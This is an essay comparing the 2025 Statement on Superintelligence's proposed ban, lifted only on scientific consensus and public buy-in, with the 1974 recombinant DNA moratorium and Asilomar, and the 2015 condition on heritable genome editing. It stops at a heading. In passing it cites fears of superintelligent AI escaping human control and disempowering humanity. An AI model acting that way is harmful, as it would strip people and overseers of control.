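# Research moratoria lifted only on expert or public agreement, as precedents for a ban on superintelligence

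## What a conditional ban is, and the 2025 statement on superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from new technology, released its *Statement on Superintelligence* on 22 October 2025. Signatories of the one-sentence public appeal ask for a ban on developing superintelligence, "not lifted before" two conditions hold: "broad scientific consensus" that the work "will be done safely and controllably", and "strong public buy-in". A paragraph above the appeal describes superintelligence, which nobody has yet built, as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". It also lists what the institute fears from such systems: people losing their economic role, their liberties and their control over events, threats to national security, and possibly human extinction.

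A conditional ban has no end date, but those who propose it intend it to end once others agree that it should. Researchers and governments have tried similar arrangements before, mostly in biology. In 1974 a group of scientists asked their colleagues to hold off from certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which is DNA from different organisms joined in the laboratory. In 2015 the organisers of an international summit made wide agreement in society a condition for heritable genome editing, which means changing the DNA of eggs, sperm or embryos used to start a pregnancy, so that descendants inherit the change. The outcomes of these earlier conditions are indirect evidence of how a ban on superintelligence until there is consensus would work.

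The statement drew signatures quickly. *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, a Future of Life Institute newsletter from the end of October 2025, reports almost 65,000 (the headline rounds up). A copy of the statement's website from 26 July 2026 shows 71,390, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. Another page on the institute's own site shows 134,015 with no breakdown, so 71,390 is the safer figure to use.

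Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, three of the best-known researchers in AI, signed the statement. So did eight Nobel laureates, seven former members of the US Congress from both parties, and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, some of the companies that a ban would affect first. Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser, also signed. The Center for AI Safety, a separate nonprofit, called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. The group is broad, but the list doesn't measure opposition, because people who think that companies could build superintelligence safely had nothing to sign.

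### Permanent bans, fixed pauses and conditional bans

People who want to stop an activity have three broad options, which differ in how the stop ends. A permanent ban ends only if lawmakers repeal it. A pause of fixed length ends on a set date. A conditional ban ends when a specified condition is met, however long that takes. A moratorium is a halt to a defined activity that is meant to end eventually, so the term covers both fixed pauses and conditional bans. It may rest on law or only on a promise.

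US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026. According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, published by Sanders' office, the act would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of "advanced AI" until a federal regulator has set safety rules. Anyone could check whether the regulator had issued its rules, and the pause could end without the approval of scientists or voters.

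In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute had itself called, in *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), for all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. The 2025 statement does not ask laboratories to halt their next training run. It targets a technology that does not yet exist, and lifting the ban would depend on scientific and public opinion rather than on a number of months.

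The laboratories did not stop. Half a year later, Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, told The Guardian (2023) that he had not expected them to, and blamed a "race to the bottom" between companies. The institute issued a press release when the six months ended, *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023).

Even if the pause had held, its fixed length would have been a weakness. The letter called for laboratories and independent experts to spend the six months writing safety protocols that would make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", and it also called for new regulators, audits and liability rules. Yet the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) conceded that the governance part would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". A pause with a set end date can expire before the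 work is finished. A pause that lasts until a condition is met avoids that problem, but someone has to decide when the condition has been met.

The institute has long treated the biological cases as precedents. The 2023 letter supports its claim that society has paused dangerous technologies before with a footnote listing human cloning, human germline modification (heritable genome editing), gain-of-function research (which gives pathogens new or stronger properties), and eugenics. For readers who doubt that such a pause has ever happened, the FAQs cite the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA. Neither text explains how those pauses ended or who ended them.

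Some appeals to slow AI fit none of the three types. Diario TI's *Team Human reúne a creadores de YouTube para pedir límites* (2026) distinguishes the 2025 statement from *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 letter that 1,386 employees of AI companies had signed by early October. Those employees ask the US government to back an international effort to build the technical and political means of slowing AI deliberately, but they leave open when anyone should use those means.

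### Six questions to ask of any conditional ban

Unlike a pause with a fixed end date, a conditional ban requires somebody to announce that its condition holds, so its effect depends on details that a short appeal can leave out. Six questions help identify those details, and they apply to voluntary pauses among biologists as well as treaties between states.

1. **What does the ban stop?** It may cover a whole field, a type of experiment, or a product with certain properties.
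2. **What ends the stop?** It may be a date, a finding, an agreement, or some combination.
3. **Who judges?** The judge is the person or body that decides whether the condition has come true.
4. **By what decision rule?** The rule fixes how much agreement the judge needs: a majority, a supermajority such as three-quarters, the absence of any objection, or unanimity.
5. **What is the default?** If nobody decides anything, the ban either continues or lapses.
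6. **Whom does it bind, and how?** Laws, treaties, funding rules and professional promises reach different people and carry different penalties.

The same expert opinions can end a ban or keep it in place, depending on the decision rule. Suppose 100 experts vote on whether a ban should end, and 60 say yes, 10 say no and 30 abstain. Under a simple majority rule, the ban ends. Under a three-quarters rule, it ends if only the votes cast count, since 60 of 70 is 86%, but continues if all 100 experts count. Under a no-objection rule, it continues, and even one opponent would be enough to keep it in place. The ordinary meaning of "broad consensus" doesn't settle whether this vote qualifies.

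### The 2025 statement as a worked example

The statement proposes a ban on developing superintelligence, which it defines by what a finished system could do. Developers learn what a system can do only by building and testing it, so it is hard to tell in advance which work the ban covers. The definition also varies between texts. The institute's launch announcement, Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026), which the institute's website now dates to March 2026, describes a system better than all humans at "most" cognitive tasks, while the statement uses "essentially all". The summary of Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* has a much wider definition, covering any system that matches human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks" or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.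 A ban using that definition would start restricting development far earlier than one using the institute's.

The blogger thezvi, who signed the statement, reads the ban in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* as covering any action with a substantial chance of directly causing superintelligence. He adds that the statement's loudest opponents do not expect superintelligence within the next few years, so on their own forecasts the ban would hardly affect current work. That is a fair reply to critics who call it a ban on AI in general, but it does not help a regulator who has to rule on a particular training run.

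The ban could be lifted only when there is both consensus among scientists and buy-in from the public. The phrase "not lifted before" sets the earliest point for lifting it, so a government could keep the prohibition after both conditions were met and still follow the text.

The statement doesn't specify who would decide whether its conditions had been met. A national academy, a UN panel, a regulator or a parliament could decide, or a referendum could settle the second condition, and the choice would affect whose agreement counts. Scientific consensus might mean agreement among machine-learning researchers, many of whom work for the companies that want to build the system, among specialists in AI safety, or across the sciences generally. "Public" might mean Americans, whom the institute polled at the launch, or everyone a superintelligent system could affect. The statement also sets no thresholds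 for "broad" and "strong".

The proposed ban would stay in place by default if nobody ever convened a panel or counted opinions, which has led critics to object that it would never end. No government has yet enacted it, and until one does, companies may go on working towards superintelligence without any consensus.

The statement currently binds nobody. The word "prohibition" suggests law, but the statement is addressed to no one, whereas the 2023 letter called first on the laboratories and then on governments. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) quoted both the letter and the statement in the findings of a draft bill from March 2026. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, goes furthest in filling in what the statement leaves out. Its draft treaty caps the computing power used in training and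 gives the decisions to a council led by the United States and China.

Supporters regard the statement's gaps as deliberate. In the exchanges that thezvi collected, Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, said the statement he signed was "not an actual detailed policy proposal". Tegmark compared it to early demands to end child labour, when campaigners did not first have to define "child" or "labour". Dean Ball, a critic who writes on AI policy, answered that restrictions on child labour are far easier to put into practice.

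The comparison is also limited because a ban on child labour has no condition for ending it, so lawmakers could settle its definitions later and never needed anyone to decide when it was over. The 2025 statement is also vague about the conditions for lifting the ban, where vagueness matters more. If a government adopted the wording as it stands, somebody would dispute its right to end the ban or to keep it in place.

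Ball objected to the same clause. He wrote that he would have kept quiet if the statement had said simply that nobody should ever develop superintelligence, and that "It is the 'until proven safe' issue that concerns me", because he could not see how existing research would continue in practice. This surprised Kokotajlo, who had thought the clause was a concession to people like Ball. But the difficulty is real, because a conditional ban, unlike a permanent one, has to leave room for research that might one day satisfy the condition, and some of that research may closely resemble the work the ban is meant to stop.

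### Conditions about evidence and conditions about agreement

The statement asks for consensus and does not use Ball's phrase "until proven safe". Proof of safety is an evidence condition, met when, for example, somebody has assessed the hazards of an experiment or a method of containment has passed its tests. Consensus is an agreement condition, or consensus condition, met when scientists, citizens or states come to share a view. Someone must still judge whether the evidence is good enough under an evidence condition, but the dispute is then about results. Under an agreement condition, a good study does not help to lift the ban until it changes minds, and a stubborn minority may do much to keep the ban in place whether or not its reasons are good.

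The statement's first condition combines agreement with a factual question, since scientists must agree that the development "will be done" safely. This is more demanding than agreeing that it could be. A researcher who believes that a safe method exists might still doubt that companies in a race would use it, and so could not join the consensus. The condition therefore covers the conduct of developers and governments as well as the state of the science. The second condition, public support, does not require agreement on any fact. Citizens could accept every finding on safety and still refuse because they expect to lose their jobs or their say in public affairs, both of which the statement's context paragraph lists as concerns.

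The institute and others restate the consensus condition as an evidence condition almost as soon as they repeat it. Hardin's announcement opens by calling for a prohibition until the technology is "reliably safe and controllable", and gives the actual wording, which requires scientific consensus, only further down. The announcement also reports a poll in which 64% of Americans wanted to wait for scientific agreement, but Fortune (2025) describes the same 64% as wanting to wait until superintelligence is "provably safe and controllable". Russell, in a comment published with the announcement, called the proposal "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", just a requirement for adequate safety measures. Another signatory, the former National Security Council official Jon Wolfsthal, wrote that nobody should release the technology until its developers and funders know that it cannot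 escape human control.

These versions would not all lift the ban at the same time. Russell's would suit a regulator that examines a safety case and issues a licence, while Wolfsthal's, taken literally, depends on what the developers know. Under the statement's own wording, neither a licence nor a developer's confidence would be enough if most scientists remained unconvinced. thezvi doubts that anyone could ever strictly prove a superintelligence safe. He would accept reducing the risk to an acceptable level, but this again leaves open who decides what is acceptable.

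The older cases also mix evidence and agreement, which can go wrong in two ways. A condition is stuck when someone has supplied the required evidence but nobody declares the condition met, usually because agreement is missing or there is no judge. A condition is dropped when later documents stop applying it although nobody ever declared it met. Scientists and officials then act as if the ban had ended, though it has no identifiable end date.

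## The 1974 recombinant DNA moratorium and the Asilomar conference

The moratorium on certain recombinant DNA experiments lasted about seven months. In July 1974, eleven American scientists publicly asked colleagues around the world to put off the experiments. In February 1975, a meeting of molecular biologists at the Asilomar conference centre in California agreed by a show of hands that most of the work could resume. The scientists who called for the moratorium had set a condition about evidence for ending it, but the evidence was thin when the meeting voted.

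### What recombinant DNA made possible

Recombinant DNA depends on restriction enzymes, proteins that cut DNA at particular sequences. In 1972 a doctoral student in Herbert Boyer's laboratory at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) isolated one of them, EcoRI. Janet Mertz and Ronald Davis at Stanford University then showed that EcoRI leaves "sticky" ends, which attach to any other DNA that the same enzyme has cut. Researchers could now join DNA from unrelated species by cutting both samples, mixing them and sealing the joins with a second enzyme. To multiply the joined DNA, they inserted it into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that a bacterium copies along with its own and passes on to its descendants.

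In 1973 Boyer and Stanley Cohen, a geneticist at Stanford, joined two plasmids that made bacteria resistant to antibiotics and inserted the result into *E. coli*, a common gut bacterium. Later that year they and John Morrow, a Stanford graduate student, attached frog DNA to a plasmid and found that bacteria transcribed the frog DNA into RNA, the first step towards making a protein. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, regards the frog experiment as the turning point because it suggested that bacteria could make insulin and other medically useful substances.

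The choice of *E. coli* also caused the alarm, because the bacterium lives in the human intestine and can pass genes to other bacteria. A dangerous gene that escaped from a laboratory might therefore spread. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to combine bacterial DNA with DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters and had already contaminated some batches of polio vaccine. Mertz, then a student in Berg's laboratory, told a summer course that she planned to multiply the virus's genes in *E. coli*. Her instructor, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object. Berg saw no real danger at first, but after consulting colleagues for several months he postponed the experiment.

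Berg's restraint lost his laboratory its lead. Yi argues that it gave an opening to Boyer and Cohen, who worked with plasmids and did not need tumour viruses. By 1972 Mertz had made molecules that could in theory multiply in *E. coli*. When someone at a conference asked whether she had tried it, she said she had destroyed them in an autoclave. Cohen and Boyer, who had broken no rule, eventually received the patents on the technique.

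In June 1973 Boyer described the plasmid work at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids. Those present voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences, the leading US scientific body, to set up a committee on the hazards, and they published the request. The Academy turned to Berg, who met with six colleagues, including James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, for one day at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in April 1974. According to Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, Berg remembered one of the group, Norton Zinder, saying that if they had any guts they would tell people not to do the experiments. Donald Fredrickson saw later events closely as director, from 1975, of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research.

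### The letter and its "until" clause

Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974) asked scientists everywhere to join them in deferring two types of experiment. Their letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, appeared in *Science* on 26 July and is now usually called the Berg letter. Type 1 was making new plasmids that could give bacteria antibiotic resistance, or an ability to make toxins, that those bacteria did not already have. It also covered plasmids with new combinations of resistance. Type 2 was joining DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to plasmids or to other viral DNA that can copy itself.

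The signatories asked researchers only to weigh carefully any plans to link animal DNA to plasmids or bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria). Animal cells often contain sequences that also occur in tumour viruses, so a researcher might unknowingly transfer one. Other recombinant DNA research could continue. The boundaries were narrow and technical, and a biologist could usually tell from an experiment's design whether the request applied.

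Researchers were to defer experiments of types 1 and 2 until somebody had evaluated the hazards of the new molecules better, or "until adequate methods are developed for preventing their spread". Either condition was enough, so work could resume under adequate containment even if the hazards remained uncertain. Neither condition mentions consensus, public approval or a vote.

At the end of the letter, the signatories repeated the request in looser terms, urging colleagues not to begin the two types of experiment "until attempts have been made to evaluate the hazards" and there was "some resolution of the outstanding questions". On this wording, an honest attempt with a partly inconclusive result might suffice, which is a much weaker condition than having adequate methods for preventing spread.

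"Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules," the 1974 letter that called for the moratorium, did not say who would decide when to end it. It asked the director of the NIH to consider setting up an advisory committee to oversee research on the hazards, develop ways of limiting the molecules' spread and write guidelines. It also called for an international meeting early in 1975 to review progress and discuss what to do next. Neither the committee nor the meeting had an explicit mandate to end the pause. If neither had acted, the request would have stood indefinitely, though researchers would have faced no penalty for ignoring it.

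A condition of this kind may be impossible to meet if the ban stops the research needed to meet it. Fredrickson describes scientists at Asilomar facing this problem with animal genes, since the experiments they feared were the ones that would eventually answer their questions. The letter was narrow enough that, during the pause, microbiologists could still test how well laboratory strains of *E. coli* pass plasmids to other gut bacteria. Two British researchers, Ephraim Anderson and William Smith, presented evidence at Asilomar that the risk was low for the standard strain, K-12.

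### How the Asilomar meeting reached a decision

The international meeting opened on 24 February 1975. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, in *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, counted 155 participants: 83 from US institutions, 51 from institutions abroad and 21 from the news media. Fredrickson's count differs slightly. The organisers looked for people who were doing or planning recombinant DNA research and for experts who could help assess its hazards, and Berg made the final selection. They did not seek official government representatives, but European governments had some part in the meeting. According to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, the intergovernmental body behind the European Molecular Biology Organization set aside about $6,000 for a delegation.

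The organisers considered inviting Ethan Signer, an MIT biologist who wanted the meeting to discuss eugenics and the control of research, but did not. On the third day participants received an open letter from Science for the People, a group of politically active scientists to which Signer had ties. Its signatories did not believe that molecular biologists could regulate the field wisely on their own, and they wanted the moratorium to continue until new arrangements for public participation were in place. This was a different condition for lifting the moratorium, which no finding about bacteria could meet, and the conference never formally discussed it.

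David Baltimore, an MIT virologist and one of the organisers, had set the agenda on the first morning. Yi, drawing on the sociologist Sheldon Krimsky, reports that Baltimore ruled out two subjects, the genetic engineering of human beings and military uses of the technique. Baltimore also told the audience that the organisers would bring a summary statement to the last session for discussion and consensus, and that if the meeting could not agree there was nobody else to turn to. Whether the pause should end therefore came to depend on agreement, which the 1974 letter had never required.

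Three working groups proposed rules for different kinds of DNA, and specialists in each area suspected that outsiders were about to restrict their research. Watson, who had signed the letter, called for an end to the moratorium without the detailed restrictions that the plasmid group wanted. Maxine Singer, an NIH biochemist and co-organiser, asked him what had changed in six months. Andrew Lewis, an NIH virologist, took the opposite position from Watson and filed a minority report, alone, asking that nobody combine animal virus DNA until safer carriers existed. His working group later endorsed much of his position.

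Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, England, did the most to find a compromise between these positions. He promoted "biological containment", which meant weakening bacteria and plasmids so that they could not survive outside the laboratory. One group of specialists designed a safer bacteriophage overnight.

On the third evening, a panel of lawyers put a different kind of pressure on the scientists. One, Roger Dworkin, described how injured workers might sue and suggested that the secretary of labor might gain authority over the research. Fredrickson writes that the scientists left determined to unite and finish what they had begun. Their agreement the next morning therefore reflected a shared interest in avoiding outside control as well as a shared view of the hazards.

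The organisers wrote a provisional statement overnight and handed it out on the last morning, with a deadline of noon. Someone asked whether participants would vote on each paragraph. Berg said he preferred a less formal way of finding consensus, but Brenner pressed for a reaction to one sentence: "Work should proceed, but with appropriate safeguards; the pause is over." Participants raised their hands, and Berg recorded an overwhelming consensus.

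Participants then argued for hours over containment levels. As the lunch bell rang, Berg called a vote on the whole text as a provisional statement. Cohen protested that he could not support wording he had not seen. Witnesses counted four or five votes against, including those of Watson, Cohen and the Nobel-winning geneticist Joshua Lederberg. Waclaw Szybalski and Philippe Kourilsky later said they had also voted no. Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"* (2015) names only Watson and Lederberg as opponents, who warned that regulating risks nobody could yet quantify might bring police into the laboratory.

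Nobody had set a threshold for agreement, and the chairman judged the vote by eye. If all 134 participants who were not journalists were in the room, the five opponents made up less than 4% of them, which would meet any ordinary standard of broad consensus. Under a no-objection rule, however, those five would have kept the moratorium in place. At least one of them, Watson, did not want that. He voted no because he objected to the restrictions that came with the restart.

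Berg and the other organisers also revised the text that the participants had approved, to take in the votes and later written comments. They left out one section that the participants had not discussed and that the organisers considered relevant mainly to the United States, and they added an outline of possible ways to monitor compliance. A committee of the National Academy approved the revised report on 20 May, and *Science* published it on 6 June.

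### What the meeting allowed and what it deferred

Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, wrote that evaluating the hazards had proved "extremely difficult", and gave their ignorance as the reason for caution. They knew little about how laboratory bacteria survive outside the laboratory and nothing about whether bacteria carrying animal DNA could infect higher organisms. The first alternative in the 1974 condition, better evaluation of the hazards, was at most partly met.

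The scientists at Asilomar relied on the second alternative, containment. They described four levels of containment and proposed matching the level to the estimated risk of each experiment, rather than making a single finding that containment was adequate. Protection would be stricter at first and adjusted as knowledge improved.

| Level | Experiments it was meant for | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
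| Minimal | Researchers can assess the hazard accurately and expect it to be minimal | Ordinary practice of a clinical laboratory: no eating or smoking, laboratory coats, prompt disinfection |
| Low | The new organism is unlikely to be much more harmful than the original or to resist treatment | No pipetting by mouth, limited access, safety cabinets for work that may create aerosols |
| Moderate | The work may produce an agent with significant potential to cause disease or ecological disruption | Gloves, negative air pressure, filters on vacuum lines, weakened bacteria and carriers |
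| High | The organism could cause severe disease or ecological disruption | Air locks, showers and changes of clothing, treatment of air and waste, rigorously tested bacteria and carriers |

Most of the work that the letter had stopped could now resume at one of the higher containment levels. For type 2 experiments, which place DNA from animal viruses in bacteria, the Summary Statement required moderate containment and hosts shown to have a limited ability to grow outside the laboratory. Experiments that extended the antibiotic resistance of human pathogens, which were part of type 1, needed moderate or high containment. The conference tightened the rules for cloning DNA from mammals and birds, which the letter had asked researchers only to weigh carefully. This work now also required moderate containment and weakened hosts.

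Three groups of experiments stayed off limits: cloning DNA from highly pathogenic organisms, cloning DNA that contained toxin genes, and growing more than ten litres of a culture whose recombinant DNA could make harmful products. Berg and his co-authors gave no end date for these deferrals but tied them to the carriers, hosts and containment then available, so that the experiments could be reconsidered as techniques improved. *Trust in Science* describes the conference as having refined and partially lifted the ban.

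Some of the containment measures were not yet available. The Summary Statement reported that weakened bacteria and plasmids would become available "in the near future", and put off certain work until they did. Because the wording of the 1974 letter was ambiguous, critics could fairly say that the meeting had relaxed the condition before anybody had fully met it. But the participants had also done what the looser sentence at the end of the letter asked for, since they had tried to evaluate the hazards and had resolved some of the questions.

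### The NIH Guidelines and the advisory committee

On 28 February 1975, the day after the conference, the NIH's new Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee met for the first time and adopted the provisional statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. The NIH published full Guidelines in July 1976.

The US National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* explains that the rules gave each type of experiment a physical containment level, from P1 (standard practice) to P4 (air locks, protective clothing and showers), and a biological containment level, from EK1 to EK3. EK1 meant the ordinary K-12 strain of *E. coli*. EK2 meant a strain so weakened that on average only one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory, and for EK3 researchers had to confirm this by feeding the bacteria to animals. The NIH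 could enforce the rules by withholding grants, since it paid for the vast majority of the work.

This arrangement settled who would decide, which the 1974 letter had left open. According to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*, the biochemist Erwin Chargaff saw an irreconcilable conflict of interest in having one agency both fund and regulate the research. At a public hearing on the draft, the microbiologist Roy Curtiss, an Asilomar participant, warned that the scientists who wrote the rules might appear to have a stake in them, and urged the NIH to consult a wider range of groups. Others pointed out that companies without federal money did not have to follow the rules. The NIH published the Guidelines largely as its scientific advisers had recommended.

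By then the dispute had spread well beyond the laboratories. Fredrickson describes scientists who returned from Asilomar to find themselves "on the barricades" in towns such as Ann Arbor and Cambridge, Massachusetts, the home of Harvard and MIT. The Cambridge city council declared its own moratorium and set up a citizen review board, which gave lay people the kind of role they had lacked at Asilomar. Elsewhere, opponents sought court injunctions. Members of Congress drafted bills to govern the research, but none became law.

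Most of the evidence that the 1974 letter had asked for arrived after the moratorium ended. In 1977 a conference at Falmouth concluded that nobody was likely to turn the K-12 strain of *E. coli* into a dangerous epidemic strain by accident. Biologists also discovered introns, stretches inside animal genes that bacteria cannot process, which made it less likely that a stray animal gene would produce anything harmful in *E. coli*. The NIH began to relax its rules substantially at the end of 1978, almost four years after Asilomar. Much of the delay came from the difficulty of learning about the hazards, and research under containment helped biologists to understand them. From 1979 a larger committee, with members from more varied backgrounds, oversaw the rules.

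Walters, Cook-Deegan and Adashi (2021) report in *Governing Heritable Human Genome Editing* that the committee's original task was winding down by 1982, because laboratory work with recombinant DNA had proved generally safe. The committee then took on the public review of proposals to transfer genes into patients, which Martin Cline's premature attempt at gene therapy in 1980 had made urgent. In April 1985 three members of a working group drafted a paragraph over lunch stating that the committee would not "at present" entertain proposals for changes that a patient's children would inherit.

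That refusal had no end date and no condition for lifting it. It survived with minor changes in wording until 26 April 2019, when the committee's oversight role ended. No federal body has since taken over its public review of individual proposals, so the statement no longer has any practical application, as Walters and his co-authors point out. The committee's limit therefore lapsed without anyone deciding that heritable changes were acceptable, and a separate provision in US budget law still blocks them.

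### Whether the moratorium held

The National Library of Medicine states that scientists "universally observed" the 1974 moratorium, and the Center for Genetics and Society, a group critical of human genetic engineering, has reprinted an article saying that it was unprecedented, "but it worked". The Berg letter provided for no inspections or reports, so the claim rests on the absence of known breaches in a small field whose members followed one another's work closely. That is reasonable evidence for large or famous laboratories and weaker evidence for the rest.

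Curtiss sent a 16-page memorandum to the signatories and hundreds of copies to other biologists. In it he pledged to stop his type 1 experiments and not to begin any of type 2. He argued for stricter limits in some respects, so he was a willing participant. Anderson disliked the letter and told *Nature* that he wished it had been "presented less pompously", but he still came to Asilomar and argued his case there.

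Several things made the moratorium easier to follow. It was short, and everyone knew that a meeting would review it within months. It covered only a few kinds of experiment, so competing researchers had other work to do. The law professor Hank Greely, in Stanford Law School's *Of Science, CRISPR-Cas9, and Asilomar* (2015), accurately calls it "totally informal and non-binding", but a leading biologist who ignored it would have had to publish the results to the colleagues who had asked for restraint.

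The clearest breach on record came two years later, under the NIH Guidelines. In early 1977 Axel Ullrich, a postdoctoral researcher in Howard Goodman's laboratory at UCSF, was trying to clone the rat insulin gene. According to Yi, Ullrich used a plasmid called pBR322, believing it was approved and not knowing that it still needed certification. The experiments ran from 16 January to 3 March. The group learned of the breach on 4 February but kept working with the clones long enough to show that one contained insulin sequences. It destroyed them only later.

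The university investigated after rumours spread and a reporter telephoned Boyer about them. Neither the NIH nor its committee had detected the problem. The group's paper in *Science* described the use of a different plasmid, pMB9, but doubts arose because the researchers would have had to finish the experiment within three weeks of that plasmid's certification. Yi does not claim that anyone proved the suspicion. An observer who spent time in Boyer's laboratory during the same period wrote that among the young scientists racing to clone insulin "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules".

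This episode shows how self-restraint weakened once the field had a commercial prize in view, but not that biologists broke the 1974 moratorium. Boyer, who had founded Genentech in April 1976 to make products such as insulin, also found a lawful way round the Guidelines. They were strictest for genes taken from animals and viruses, so Genentech had chemists build an artificial insulin gene, which the Guidelines did not cover. Walters and his co-authors conclude that public and private laboratories complied with NIH review in the late 1970s "with only a few exceptions". That is a good record for a largely voluntary system, but the UCSF case suggests that there may have been other exceptions that never became known.

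### The critics and the defence

The most persistent criticism of Asilomar is that its participants in 1975 treated risk as a technical matter and left its ethical and social side off the agenda. Yi counts Krimsky and J. Benjamin Hurlbut among several scholars who make this objection. *Limits of Responsibility* (Hurlbut 2015) took up the subject when a group of biologists and ethicists called for a pause on heritable genome editing and a new public discussion. Experts on bacteria seem the natural judges of whether a bacterium might escape, but they have no special claim to decide whether to have genetic engineering at all, or who should profit from it.

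The Asilomar conference excluded human genetic engineering by design and did not discuss the Science for the People letter. Mertz, whose plan had started the controversy, said that society, not scientists, should decide whether a discovery was to its benefit. Matthew Cobb, in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* (2025), questions how well the meeting represented even scientists. Matthew Meselson, a molecular biologist who campaigned against biological weapons, did not attend, although he could have explained a danger that the organisers had set aside. Cobb adds that most molecular biologists took no part in the debate, and that some of them may not have been interested.

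The discussions also left out commercial interests. Stanford applied for a patent on the Cohen–Boyer technique in November 1974, after both inventors had signed a letter asking others to wait. In January 1975 Morrow wrote to Berg about the application, and in a letter to Cohen and Boyer he insisted that the patent must not restrain other scientists' work. According to an earlier work by Cobb that Yi cites, Berg feared that publicity about the application would derail the safety discussions. At the conference Robert Helling, a co-author of the first plasmid experiment, asked Cohen about the application and got no answer. Most participants therefore judged the pause without knowing that some of those who had called for it stood to gain from the technique, although Cohen insisted that he would receive nothing.

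In the participants' defence, the 1974 letter concerned biohazards, and the meeting had three and a half days to decide whether specific experiments were safe enough to resume. The participants argued even about the properties of *E. coli*, and were unlikely to settle the future of eugenics as well. The organisers had also admitted the press and brought in lawyers, who told them bluntly that the public would have its say. According to the National Library of Medicine, Berg later reflected that the technology's eventual success may owe much to the early decision to err on the side of caution.

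The absence of the feared epidemics does not show that the precautions worked, because the danger may never have been serious. Later research on K-12 suggests that it was not serious for many of the experiments, as critics such as Watson had suspected in 1975. Fredrickson judges the meeting by what its participants could have known, not by the absence of disasters or the later benefits. By that standard, their caution was reasonable, and so was their decision not to wait for certainty.

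The exclusion of the public is harder to defend by the same standard, since the lawyers and Science for the People had both warned about it at the time. Fredrickson himself describes half a decade of recrimination after the conference before scientists and the public repaired most of the damage. The historians who returned to Asilomar in 2025 differ from its early admirers mainly in emphasis. Yi emphasizes the patents and the race for insulin, and Cobb the people who were absent from the conference, but neither disputes that researchers stopped when asked.

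In 2015 Greely, who admires Asilomar, proposed another meeting like it to work out a moratorium on editing human embryos for reproduction. But he thought the public should have the last word on when to allow it, rather than scientists or himself. "The people, through their governments, should govern," he wrote, and he accepted that countries might reach different answers.

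## "Broad societal consensus": the 2015 condition on heritable genome editing and what became of it

In December 2015, forty years after Asilomar, Paul Berg and David Baltimore helped set another limit on genetic engineering. Baltimore chaired the committee that ran an international summit on gene editing in Washington, and Berg was a member. At the end of the summit, the committee declared heritable genome editing irresponsible until there was "broad societal consensus" on the proposed use. Over the next eight years, expert groups stopped asking for consensus, and none announced that society had reached it.

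### What CRISPR made possible

CRISPR is a gene-editing system that biologists adapted from a bacterial defence against viruses. A short strand of RNA guides an enzyme, usually Cas9, to a matching stretch of DNA. The enzyme cuts the DNA there, and the cell repairs the break. Researchers use the repair to delete, replace or insert genetic material. Older editing tools used proteins to find their targets, and proteins are harder to redesign than a strand of RNA, so CRISPR made editing much easier and cheaper.

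Somatic editing changes cells in a patient's body, such as blood cells in someone with sickle-cell disease. Unlike heritable editing, it does not affect the patient's children. Researchers worry that the enzyme may cut in the wrong place or edit only some of an embryo's cells, a result called mosaicism. Doctors can edit blood cells outside the body and check them before returning them to the patient, but Nicol, Niemeyer and colleagues (2023) point out in *Points to consider in the development of national human genome editing policy* that nobody can rule out such errors in an embryo without destroying it.

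Many couples who risk passing on a genetic disease can already avoid it through preimplantation genetic diagnosis. Clinics create embryos by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), test them and transfer only an unaffected one. But this does not work for every couple, and some object to discarding embryos. The argument for heritable editing rests mainly on these couples.

In January 2015 a small group of scientists and ethicists, including Berg, Baltimore and the CRISPR pioneer Jennifer Doudna, met in Napa, California. In a statement that spring, they opposed heritable editing for the time being and encouraged wide public discussion, but did not make consensus a condition. Soon afterwards researchers at Sun Yat-sen University in Guangzhou reported that they had used CRISPR on human embryos that could not have developed into babies. According to *Human germline genome editing and broad societal consensus*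 (Baylis, 2017), the Guangzhou paper prompted the US National Academy of Sciences to call the December summit, together with the US National Academy of Medicine, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Britain's Royal Society.

### The two conditions of December 2015

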